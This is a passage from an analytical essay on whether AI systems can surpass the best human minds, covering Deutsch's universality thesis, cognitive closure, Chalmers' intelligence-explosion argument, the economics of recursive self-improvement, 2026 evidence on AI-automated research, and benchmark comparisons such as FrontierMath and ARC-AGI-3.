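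Patel noted that more than a fifth of Americans scored at the lowest level on a national literacy survey, where people struggle to add up a bank deposit slip, and asked Deutsch whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said they could if they acquired the necessary knowledge and culture, except for people with brain defects. He compared them to a friend who says he would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. Patel replied that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQs, with a correlation of about 0.8, and said this points to differences in brain hardware. Deutsch suggested that such twins might share some unknown trait that leads parents to treat them alike.

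This last reply is weak because Deutsch does not identify the trait. But explanatory universality doesn't depend on the reply. People's brains could differ from birth in speed and working memory and still be able to understand the same explanations, as two computers can run the same programs at different speeds.

Deutsch's better argument is that anyone who declares a subject beyond human understanding must explain why, since the bare claim could be made about anything. Mathematicians have sometimes done this by proving that certain questions are undecidable, meaning that no procedure can settle them. Deutsch thinks people would still have some understanding in these cases. If a law of physics contained an undecidable function *f*, physicists could not calculate all its values, but they could write it down and study its properties.

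This argument shifts the burden of proof without establishing the thesis. Another comment in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* points out that people would have trouble finding a counterexample, because nobody can think of an idea that no human can think of.

### A proof of 250,000 pages

Suppose a machine produces a 250,000-page proof that has no shorter version. A mathematician who reads 20 pages every day would need 12,500 days, or about 34 years, to finish it. The proof would be understandable under Deutsch's thesis, but a mathematician who began at 30 would finish at 64 and would have forgotten most of the beginning.

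A hundred mathematicians could divide the proof into shares of 2,500 pages and finish in 125 days, but none of them would know the whole argument. If each wrote a ten-page summary, they could all read the 1,000 pages of summaries in another 50 days. Everyone would then know the outline and take the details outside their own share on trust. They would have the most trouble with ideas that ran through the whole proof, because a crucial connection might lie between any two shares, and 100 shares form 4,950 pairs.

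Boudry and colleagues would call this collective understanding. They point out that probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but physicists as a community do. The word "understanding" seems reasonable when members of the group can answer one another's questions and apply the result to new cases, but much less so if each reader can only confirm that a few thousand pages contain no errors.

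Deutsch's remedy for limited memory is to add more. Patel doubted that people could extend their brains so easily, and nobody can yet add years of mathematical knowledge directly to someone's brain. Until that is possible, finite memory limits which theories a person can hold in mind at once. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* includes the objection that this quantitative limit is in effect a qualitative one. The objection also applies to machines, which are finite too, although their limits could be much looser.

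### Cognitive closure

The opposite thesis is that people could never grasp some truths, however much time they had. McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), called this cognitive closure. A type of mind is closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to an understanding of it. Monkeys can grasp some things that rats cannot, and people can grasp some things that monkeys cannot, such as what an electron is. McGinn saw no reason why this progression should end with humans.

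A mind that cannot grasp an explanation may still notice that it lacks one. McGinn imagines a creature whose ideas are all copies of what it has perceived. It could watch water boil and wonder why, but it could never explain the boiling because it could not form the concept of an atom.

McGinn thinks that people are in this position with consciousness. Some natural property of the brain must explain why we have experiences, since otherwise consciousness would be a miracle. But looking inward reveals only the experiences, not how they are connected to the brain. He also argues that a full theory of how brains produce experiences would apply to bats, so it seems we could learn from it what echolocation feels like, which he thinks people cannot know.

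More generally, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people can in principle solve, from mysteries, which they cannot. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, Chomsky (2014) considers it a truism of biology that mysteries exist. The genes that enable us to grow arms and legs also prevent us from growing wings, and he expects our innate mental abilities to come with similar limits. Rats never learn to run a maze that depends on prime numbers, however much training they receive. What counts as a mystery depends on the species, so a mystery for rats need not be one for people. Chomsky (2020) still thinks people should push against their limits while trying to discover them.

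Chomsky's best example comes from physics. Galileo and Descartes thought that understanding nature meant seeing how it worked as a machine, with parts pushing on other parts. Newton's gravity acts across empty space, which Newton himself considered absurd. In Chomsky's account, physicists never made such action conceivable. They settled for the more modest goal of finding intelligible theories of the world, rather than showing that the world itself was intelligible. If he is right, science has already given up the kind of understanding Galileo and Descartes sought and has still been very successful.

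The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued from the structure of minds in general. Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, sets out his reasoning in steps:

1. Human minds have a built-in structure.
2. Any mind with a built-in structure has constraints on what it can think.
3. Any mind with such constraints is closed to some significant truths.
4. So human minds are closed to some significant truths.

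If this argument holds for humans, it also holds for machines, because an AI model has a structure too. The truths a machine cannot grasp might differ from those we cannot, leaving it with no overall advantage. Fodor raised a similar possibility in *Too hard for our kind of mind* (London Review of Books), summarising McGinn as saying that people are either not smart enough to explain consciousness or "smart in the wrong way".

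### Tools and other people

Vlerick rejects the third step, because a limit on how someone can represent a thing need not stop them from representing it. One creature might locate a point by coordinates, and another by dividing space into ever smaller boxes. Even if neither could think in the other's way, both could specify the same point as precisely as they liked. This answers Fodor's argument as stated, but it doesn't show that human ways of thinking can represent everything, and Vlerick accepts that some truths may be beyond us.

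He also thinks that the advocates of closure are wrong to consider only the unaided mind. McGinn compared our intellectual limits to our inability to fly, but people do fly, in aeroplanes. Scientists similarly think with the help of mathematics, writing, computers and one another. Vlerick discusses a colour-blind man who learns to classify objects as red by asking his wife, and who can then use the category correctly without seeing the colour.

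That example is less encouraging for claim 2. The man depends on his wife's honesty and would not notice if she misled him. He could check her answers with an instrument that measures wavelengths of light, and people who depended on a machine's judgement would need some equivalent way to check it.

In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) distinguish having a true theory from being able to grasp it. They argue that McGinn's evidence, which is largely bewilderment, concerns only the ability to grasp a theory. For example, physicists use quantum mechanics to make extremely accurate predictions, but many of them find it impossible to picture a particle in two places at once.

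This is a good reply to McGinn if the question is whether science can continue. But claim 2 also covers the loss of understanding, and Vlerick and Boudry explicitly allow that people might have a true theory and never grasp it. Whether this would count as a loss depends on what they fail to grasp. A physicist who cannot picture superposition can still derive its consequences, explain an experiment with it and design a new one. She understands a great deal if the standard is being able to explain a result and apply it to new cases. Someone who could only type questions into a machine and copy down its correct predictions would understand very little by that standard.

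Boudry and colleagues are more hopeful about human understanding. They describe how physics students build intuitions through metaphors such as waves and orbits, discard misleading ones, and eventually sense that a calculation is wrong before they can say why. They also imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and concluded that creatures adapted to slow speeds and weak gravity would never understand curved space-time. The aliens would have been wrong, even though human brains have changed little since then.

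Boudry and colleagues expect any limit to appear as a gradual slowing, in which each advance takes more effort than the last, and they doubt that science will come to a sudden stop. The historical record seems to support this view, but machine intellects that were faster or more numerous could still get further than people. Boudry and colleagues also concede that some theories might eventually be too hard for anyone to grasp.

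They would require anyone who asserts closure to show that no possible combination of tools could help. That is too much to ask, since nobody can list all future tools. Allowing any tool also makes the human mind very hard to define. If the tools include a superintelligent machine, people can "understand" whatever the machine understands just by owning it. The argument is more useful if it counts only tools that leave people able to explain the result themselves.

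McGinn's case covers at most a few problems that have always puzzled philosophers, such as consciousness and free will. It gives little reason to expect problems in protein chemistry or number theory to be beyond human understanding. But in *Mysterianism Revisited*, McGinn (2014) describes science as the name we give to whatever our minds can understand. If that is right, the success of existing sciences is poor evidence that humans could have developed every possible science.

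### Limits on any intellect

Some limits apply to every possible mind. In *Science with ASI*, Hamid states a personal belief that even a superintelligence would always face unsolved problems. Mathematics provides firmer grounds for part of this belief.

**Undecidable problems.** In the 1937 paper, Turing proved that no program can answer certain questions correctly in every case. The best-known such question is whether a given program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could always predict this correctly. Then we could write a program D that takes any program as input, uses H to predict whether that program would stop when given its own code, and does the opposite. When D is given its own code, it stops if H predicts that it will run forever, and runs forever if H predicts that it will stop. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist. A superintelligence could settle many cases that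 people can't, but no single method could settle every case.

In any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, no computable formula can use the length of a theorem to set a maximum length for its shortest proof. If one could, a program could decide whether any statement had a proof by trying every proof up to that length, which is impossible. Some short questions therefore have answers whose proofs are all too long for any physical mind to read.

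A program can solve **intractable problems** in principle but may take far too long. A salesman who wants the shortest tour of 20 cities has about 6 × 10^16 tours to choose from. A computer that checked a billion a second would need about two years. With 25 cities, it would need about ten million years. Clever methods help a great deal, and by 2006 researchers had found the shortest tour for a case with 85,900 stops. But computer scientists know of no method that is fast in every case, and most suspect that none exists. If the time a problem takes doubles with each added item, a machine a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items.

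In chaotic systems, tiny errors grow quickly. If the error in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by about 20 days, and measurements a million times more accurate by 40. The real gain would be smaller because errors in small features such as individual clouds grow much faster. Meteorologists usually put the limit for detailed forecasts at around two weeks. National weather services already produce useful forecasts for about ten days, so a superintelligence would have little room to improve on them.

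Vlerick and Boudry mention two further limits that would apply even to a "god-like mind". Nobody can observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe, and if some natural processes are truly random, nobody can predict their outcomes with certainty.

Slow experiments limit how much faster thinking can speed up science. An astronomer who wants to see a planet with a one-year orbit cross its star three times has to wait at least two years. If a four-year project consists of three years of thought and one year of waiting, an infinitely fast thinker could finish it in one year. If it consists of one year of thought and three years of waiting, the same thinker would still need three years. This limit is looser than the mathematical ones, because a better scientist might choose a quicker experiment or find the answer in existing data.

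A mailing-list post, *Chomsky & Penrose on the Explicable and Inexplicable*, separates formal obstacles of this kind from "banal" ones, such as running out of time or luck before the human species ends. A machine could do a great deal about the banal obstacles, which stop most human research, but nothing about the formal ones.

### If Deutsch is right, and if he is wrong

If Deutsch is right, Bostrom's quality superintelligence is impossible, at least for understanding. Machines could still exceed people in speed and number, which could be enough to make claim 2 true. If machines publish 1,000 pages of important argument a day, 50 full-time readers can keep up by reading 20 pages each. If machines publish a million pages a day, people need 50,000 readers or some way of choosing what to leave unread. Every result would have an explanation that a person could follow, but people would have to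 know which explanations to ask for and be willing to wait for them.

If he is wrong, some of the machines' results might have no explanation that any person could follow, even with more readers, better teaching and longer deadlines. People might still check the proofs with Lean or test the predictions in a laboratory, and they could still refuse to use the results, but they would have to decide without knowing why the results were true.

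It could be very hard to tell whether a theory is beyond human understanding or just takes a long time to learn. A group that had studied a machine's theory for ten years without understanding it would not know whether another ten years would help. The group could ask the machine, but would have no easy way to check its answer.

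## Whether people can build machines that pass the best humans

The best human minds are probably well below the limits that physics sets, but it doesn't follow that people can build better ones. The fullest argument that they can comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restates Good's intelligence explosion as a set of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He uses three labels:

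- AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average person.
- AI+ is a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
- AI++ is a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

The argument then runs:

1. AI will exist within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
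4. So AI++ will exist within centuries, give or take an extra one.

Chalmers attaches the condition "absent defeaters" to every line of his argument. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Prinz (2013), another philosopher, thought the most serious problem was that human life might end before any such machine existed, which would be a defeater.

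In an IEET article, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained that Chalmers had refused during a talk to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers's published paper does define them, but its definition of AI++ depends on how far a person is beyond a mouse, which nobody can measure.

Chalmers supports premise 1 with two arguments. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate a brain closely. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to do it faster. But in 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

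Premise 3 lays out Good's reasoning step by step. Suppose the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than the people who built it. It can design better machines than they could, so it builds one that is 10% more intelligent than itself. After 49 such steps, the latest machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as the original builders. This works only if every gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial assumption behind the premise. His evidence for it is thin. He observes that a small difference in ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between inventing the computer and producing nothing of importance, but this single comparison doesn't show that the next equal gain in ability would achieve as much.

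He also gives a version of the argument that does not need a single scale of intelligence. It requires one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a second ability that people care about, such as doing biology, that improves as the first does. If the two were only weakly connected, a machine could become an extraordinary programmer and remain a mediocre biologist.

### Extendible methods

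Premise 2 depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Having children reliably creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve this method to produce geniuses. Copying a brain into a computer has a similar drawback, because a more accurate copy is no cleverer than the original. Chalmers expected machine learning to be extendible, since engineers could improve the learning procedure or let it run for longer.

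Training on human text meets this standard only partly. The average training penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people write each possible next word. A perfect predictor of mathematicians' papers would therefore write papers like theirs, with similar mistakes. More computing power would make a model a better imitator, but its ability would be limited by that of the people it imitated.

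A model trained to predict human text can still somewhat exceed the individuals who wrote it. Someone who multiplies 83 by 97 can easily write "8051 = 83 × 97", but a model that has seen only "8051 =" must factorise the number to predict the rest. A model can also average out the errors of the people it learns from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000, and it reached a rating of about 1,500. That is a large gain, but still the level of an ordinary club player.

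In *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, Erden (2025) gives general reasons to doubt that machines can pass the best humans. He argues that no model, however large, can learn from data outside its training set, and he considers this a serious barrier to machines that would expand knowledge. He adds that neural networks tend to destroy old knowledge when they learn something new, so they cannot build up experience as people do.

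Both points are fair for a network trained once on a fixed collection of text. Reinforcement learning on checked outcomes avoids the first, because the model's own attempts become new data. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without seeing a human game, and a model that writes proofs for Lean can earn a reward for a proof no person has written. This training is limited by what the checker can recognise. The problem in Erden's second point makes learning slower and more expensive, but it doesn't prevent the next model from being better than the last, because developers can retrain a model on old and new material together.

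Learning from checked outcomes has limits too. A model has to succeed occasionally before training can reinforce its successes. If it solves a type of problem once in 1,000 attempts, 10,000 attempts will produce about ten successes to learn from, but if it succeeds once in a billion, they will almost certainly produce none. Someone also has to supply a way to check the results, so the method can clearly be extended in mathematics and programming, but much less clearly in choosing research questions.

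### How feedback can speed up or fade

In premise 2, people can do all the improving, but premise 3 needs recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do more of it. The term has no settled meaning. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, some writers use it for any feedback from one model to the next, while others reserve it for growth faster than exponential or for improvement without people. The programmer Willison (2026) noticed that an essay OpenAI published in September used the abbreviation "RSI" without spelling it out.

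A simple equation shows what is at stake:

dA/dt = c × A^p

- A is the efficiency of the best training methods, so that doubling A halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A improves.
- c is a constant that depends on the number of human researchers and chips, which stay fixed.
- p is the exponent, which measures how strongly past improvement affects the speed of further improvement.

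When A doubles, the speed of improvement is multiplied by 2^p. But the next doubling requires twice as large an increase in A, so it takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the last one. Suppose the first doubling takes a year.

| Exponent | First four doublings, in years | Time to ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 1, 1.4, 2, 2.8 | 75 years | Growth slows |
| p = 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10 years | Growth stays steady |
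| p = 1.5 | 1, 0.71, 0.5, 0.35 | 3.3 years | Growth accelerates |

With p at 1.5, the equation gives infinitely many doublings in about 3.4 years. No real process could do that, so p would have to fall at some point.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) divides the exponent into two parts. One is the effect of past discoveries on later ones when the same people do the work. The other is the "core feedback loop", in which better methods produce more capable models, which then find better methods faster. The strength of a loop is the product of its links. Suppose the first part is 0.5, a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.8%, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up discovery by 0.5%. The exponent is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9, and growth slows. If the last link strengthens from 0.5 to 0.7, the exponent is 1.06 and growth accelerates. When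 Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, he assumed that such links would be strong enough.

They may also weaken as AI improves. If training consists of two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI reduces what one of them needs to almost nothing, the total only falls by about half. Further improvements to that process then save almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They name several other possible bottlenecks, including human judgement, data and the chips on which researchers run experiments. They also think that AI progress could accelerate sharply on tasks that are easy to check while remaining slow on messier ones.

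### The strength of the feedback in 2026

Most of the evidence comes from AI companies. In September Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which grades the company's AI research on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works without people). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude had reached AL4, or "leads", for 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February. At AL4, the model completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates, and none was at AL5.

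Epoch AI, a research group, designed the scale, but Anthropic took the measurements from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. The index also counts tasks, so Claude's share may not represent an equal share of the progress.

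OpenAI said in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", again by its own measurements. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. A person still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

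METR, a research group outside the companies, published a newer estimate on 5 November, after working with Anthropic and its data from August to October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If that share is right, Anthropic's pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the earlier one.

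The public can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful, saying it could help other developers go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. METR also warned that its measure covers tasks that are easy to verify and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Both would make the acceleration look larger than it was. Still, METR's doubling is better evidence than the impressions of Anthropic's staff, who said in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave those answers very little weight. Its earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had already pointed out how hard it is to get well-calibrated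 answers to such surveys.

A doubling of pace does not show whether the exponent is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate this by multiplying three quantities, whose product must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips:

- **The return to research.** They put this at about 1, because the efficiency of training methods and the resources devoted to research have both roughly tripled each year.
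- **The response of capability to better methods.** They put this at about 6.5, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests.
- **The response of research to better models.** This is the unknown, and it has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

A model that scores one point higher on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported in the spring that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over the 16 points by which models had improved since the company released its first coding agent. Since 4^(1/16) is about 1.09, the gain is about 9% a point, which is less than the required 15%. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain would be only about 4% a point.

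The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, in which efficiency grows tenfold a year across all stages of training. If their other figures stay the same, this lowers the threshold to about 7%, and 9% would pass it. But research spending has probably grown faster lately than they assume, which would raise the threshold. Their conclusion that progress is not yet self-sustaining is a reasonable best guess, but a little new data could reverse it. They also think the feedback is getting stronger. In a comparison of decisions about AI research, a Claude model from April 2026 made better choices than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

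People seem to be one of the bottlenecks. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint at Anthropic once Claude was writing so much of the code. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that by August, agents directed by individual employees were working six times as many hours as the employees, but spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. A company could remove that bottleneck by reviewing less, but humans would lose some control.

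*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that test scores may not reflect how far companies have automated their research, and proposes tracking other measures, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of wages. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says the existing evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" and concludes that an extreme intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

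### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes premise 3 in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). The hypothesis is that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that this requires a kind of growth that is rare and never lasts long, so defenders of the hypothesis need strong evidence, which Chalmers and Bostrom do not provide. Good ideas become harder to find, a single slow step can hold up a whole process, and physical resources run out. Performance also tends to grow much more slowly than the resources put into it. In fields such as chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear improvement.

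The best evidence that ideas become harder to find is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb. They defined research productivity as the growth rate in a field divided by the number of researchers working on it. Chip makers kept doubling chip density about every two years, but by the time of the study each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, halving about every 13 years.

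In the growth equation, the growth rate with a fixed number of researchers is c × A^(p−1). Chip density grew by about 35% a year while research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year. This makes p − 1 roughly −6.8/35, or −0.2, so p is about 0.8. Chip research would therefore have slowed if companies had not kept hiring.

But this exponent covers only the first of the two parts that Cunningham and colleagues distinguish, because denser chips helped engineers but couldn't do their work. If AI research had the same exponent as chip research, the core feedback loop would need to add only a little more than 0.2 to make progress accelerate. Whether it would remains uncertain. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* treats the outcome as depending on whether self-improvement outweighs diminishing returns, and the history of human research provides evidence only about diminishing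 returns.

Suppose Thorstad is right and returns diminish quickly. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% gain that leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. If the first machine is 10% more intelligent than the best person, its successors would approach a limit of 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × …, or about 1.21 times the best person's intelligence. That is far short of AI++, but it is still AI+, so claim 1 would be true.

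Passing the best humans therefore doesn't require runaway growth. Chess engines passed every human player without designing their successors, because programmers kept improving them and computers kept getting faster. AI models could do the same in science even if p were far below 1, as long as people supplied more chips, more data and better checkers. But passing the best humans by a vast margin may require an exponent above 1 or several decades of ordinary progress, as in the first row of the table. Thorstad's objections make a sudden leap to AI++ less likely, but they give little reason to think machines will stop at or below the level of the best scientists.

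### Intelligence and its surroundings

In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet objects to the idea that an intelligence could explode by itself. He argues that intelligence is always adapted to a particular body, environment and culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not even survive, because so much human behaviour depends on having a human body and growing up among people. Most of our problem-solving ability is also outside our heads, in books, tools and institutions. No individual has designed a mind better than their own, although billions of people have worked on such things over thousands of years. Chollet expects any progress to come from civilisation as a whole.

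Chollet is probably right that a brilliant machine would not get far without good surroundings, but people are already providing them. Frontier models are trained on much of what people have written and can use software, search engines and laboratory equipment. A company can also run many thousands of copies that share their results, which is closer to a research community than to a lone genius.

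He makes a stronger point about science, which already improves itself. Better instruments and mathematics help scientists make better ones, and the number of scientists has grown enormously, yet he thinks physics progressed no more between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950. He concludes that self-improving systems usually run into friction and progress at a roughly linear rate. This is another argument from diminishing returns, and the same reply applies. AI research might be able to produce its own researchers, which twentieth-century physics could not do, although the new researchers would still have to wait for experiments.

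### A claimed proof of impossibility

The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues reject even premise 1, at least for machines that learn from data. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), they imagine an engineer who can draw as many error-free examples of human behaviour as she likes. She wants a method that can learn from these examples a reasonably small program that behaves like a human in new situations noticeably more often than chance. They prove that any fast method that always did this could also solve a large class of problems for which most computer scientists believe no fast method exists. They conclude that human-like AI is out of reach in practice and that present systems are decoys.

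Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist, replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the examples. In effect, it proves that it is hard to learn some patterns of behaviour that no human would show. Human behaviour is one pattern, or a family of them, and might be much easier to learn. To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for the built-in tendencies of real learning systems, which learn some patterns much more easily than others.

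Guerzhoy's reply seems decisive against the proof as it stands. A problem can be intractable in general and still be solvable in the cases that matter, as with finding the shortest tour through 85,900 stops. The reply shows only that this theorem doesn't rule out human-like AI, not that such AI is possible. Even if someone repaired the theorem, it would have limited relevance to science. AlphaGo Zero became the best Go player in the world without behaving like a person, and a machine doesn't need to behave like one to prove theorems.

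### People with tools, in forecasting and persuasion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that surpassing unaided humans would mean much. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people became powerful mainly through technology, so human ability was never fixed by biology. They would therefore compare an AI system with a trained person or team that can also use AI.

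It is sensible to compare AI systems with people who use AI, but those people will outperform the systems only while they add something. In 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won a chess tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Today a strong chess engine gains little from a human partner. If science went the same way, a scientist with an AI system would still match the system alone, but would contribute nothing to the work.

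Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to far outperform people at relatively few real-world tasks. Many outcomes depend partly on chance, which limits how well anyone can forecast them, and they think trained people are already close to that limit. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and nobody could know more than that. A common way to score forecasts is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The best possible forecaster, even a superintelligence, would say 70% and expect a score of 0.21, while a slightly worse one who says 60% would expect 0.22.

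They predicted on this basis that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests or at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the human forecasters worked in teams with simple automated tools.

**Forecasting.** The forecasting website Metaculus runs a seasonal tournament, the Metaculus Cup, in which people and AI systems estimate the chances of events over the following months. In the summer of 2025 the best AI entrant, built by the British company Mantic, came eighth. An AI system has since won one of the seasonal cups. This is evidence against the prediction, because the field includes experienced forecasters, but the tournament only loosely matches what was predicted. The questions are not all about geopolitics, and most contestants enter as individuals. They are easier to beat than a team, since the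 average of a team's forecasts is usually more accurate than those of almost any single member. Each season also has a limited number of questions, so luck affects who wins. Several wins in a row against organised teams would be much stronger evidence.

The evidence on persuasion is stronger. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

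The experiments still didn't directly test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about persuading people to act against their own interests. Changing someone's opinion in a debate need not harm them. A donation costs the donor money, but many donors are glad to have given it, so it's at most a weak example. The prediction may still be correct as worded. Their reason for it, that skilled persuaders are already close to the limit, looks less plausible, because a machine could not then have raised nearly three times as much. A direct test would require persuading people to do something they would regret, and few ethics committees would allow it.

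## How present systems compare with the best humans

AI systems have begun to beat trained people at forecasting and persuasion, and their developers make stronger claims. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that the model "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains". The blogger Zvi quotes this remark in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He agrees that the model solves extremely hard problems, but complains that it often can't work out what its user wants.

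Brown's claim is modest, since AlphaFold and the chess engines surpassed the best people in single domains years ago. A general system that beat the best people at most scientific tasks, including those that no program can grade, would be new.

### Tests with known answers

FrontierMath, from Epoch AI, is a collection of original mathematics problems with definite answers that a program can check. Its hardest part, Tier 4, launched in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems, and the best model then scored about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the only problem in the tier that no AI had yet solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning its scores no longer distinguish between strong models.

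The two scores come from slightly different tests. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected set of 43 Tier 4 problems, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the corrections, but not most of it.

The best-known human comparison uses easier FrontierMath problems. In 2025 Epoch gave eight teams of mathematicians and students four and a half hours to work on 23 of them. The average team solved 19%, and the teams together solved 35%. They would surely have done better with several weeks. Somebody wrote each problem and knew its answer, so a perfect score can't show that a machine is better than the best person at any one of them. But the problems cover so many specialities that probably no single mathematician could solve them all. Astra is very likely better overall on this test than any individual person.

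The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a machine learns something unfamiliar. Each environment is a small game without instructions, and the player has to discover what the controls do and how to win. Members of the public can solve every environment, so the human baseline is 100%. The best frontier model scored about 0.5% in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. In September the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

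The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The lower score came from the Standard harness, which treats every company's model alike. The higher one came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers. OpenAI had earlier described how two such settings raised GPT-5.6's score. One kept the model's reasoning from step to step, and the other condensed older material to save space.

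ARC Prize uses 62.7% to compare models, which is sensible because every model is tested under the same conditions. The higher score seems at least as fair for comparing Astra with people, since people can remember what they were thinking two moves ago. But neither score shows that Astra exceeds people, because 100% on this test means doing as well as ordinary players.

EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model beat the expert solution on 86 of 100 scientific coding tasks. Each agent started from a working program and had up to 12 hours to improve it before facing tests it had not seen. GPT-6.1 Sol, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.7 also beat the experts on some tasks. This is good evidence that a model can outperform specialists at most tasks of this kind, but not at all of them, since Claude did not beat the expert solution on the other 14. Experts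 might also have improved their programs if they had been given another 12 hours or the model's help.

A system with high scores can also be unreliable. In a test of finding and using figures in real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI results in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If all questions were equally hard, the model would be right about 91% of the time on a single attempt, since 0.91^5 is about 0.62. It would therefore serve an analyst who asked each question once much better than one who needed the same right answer every time.

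### Time horizons

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR collects more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. For most tasks, it pays skilled professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times.
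3. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.

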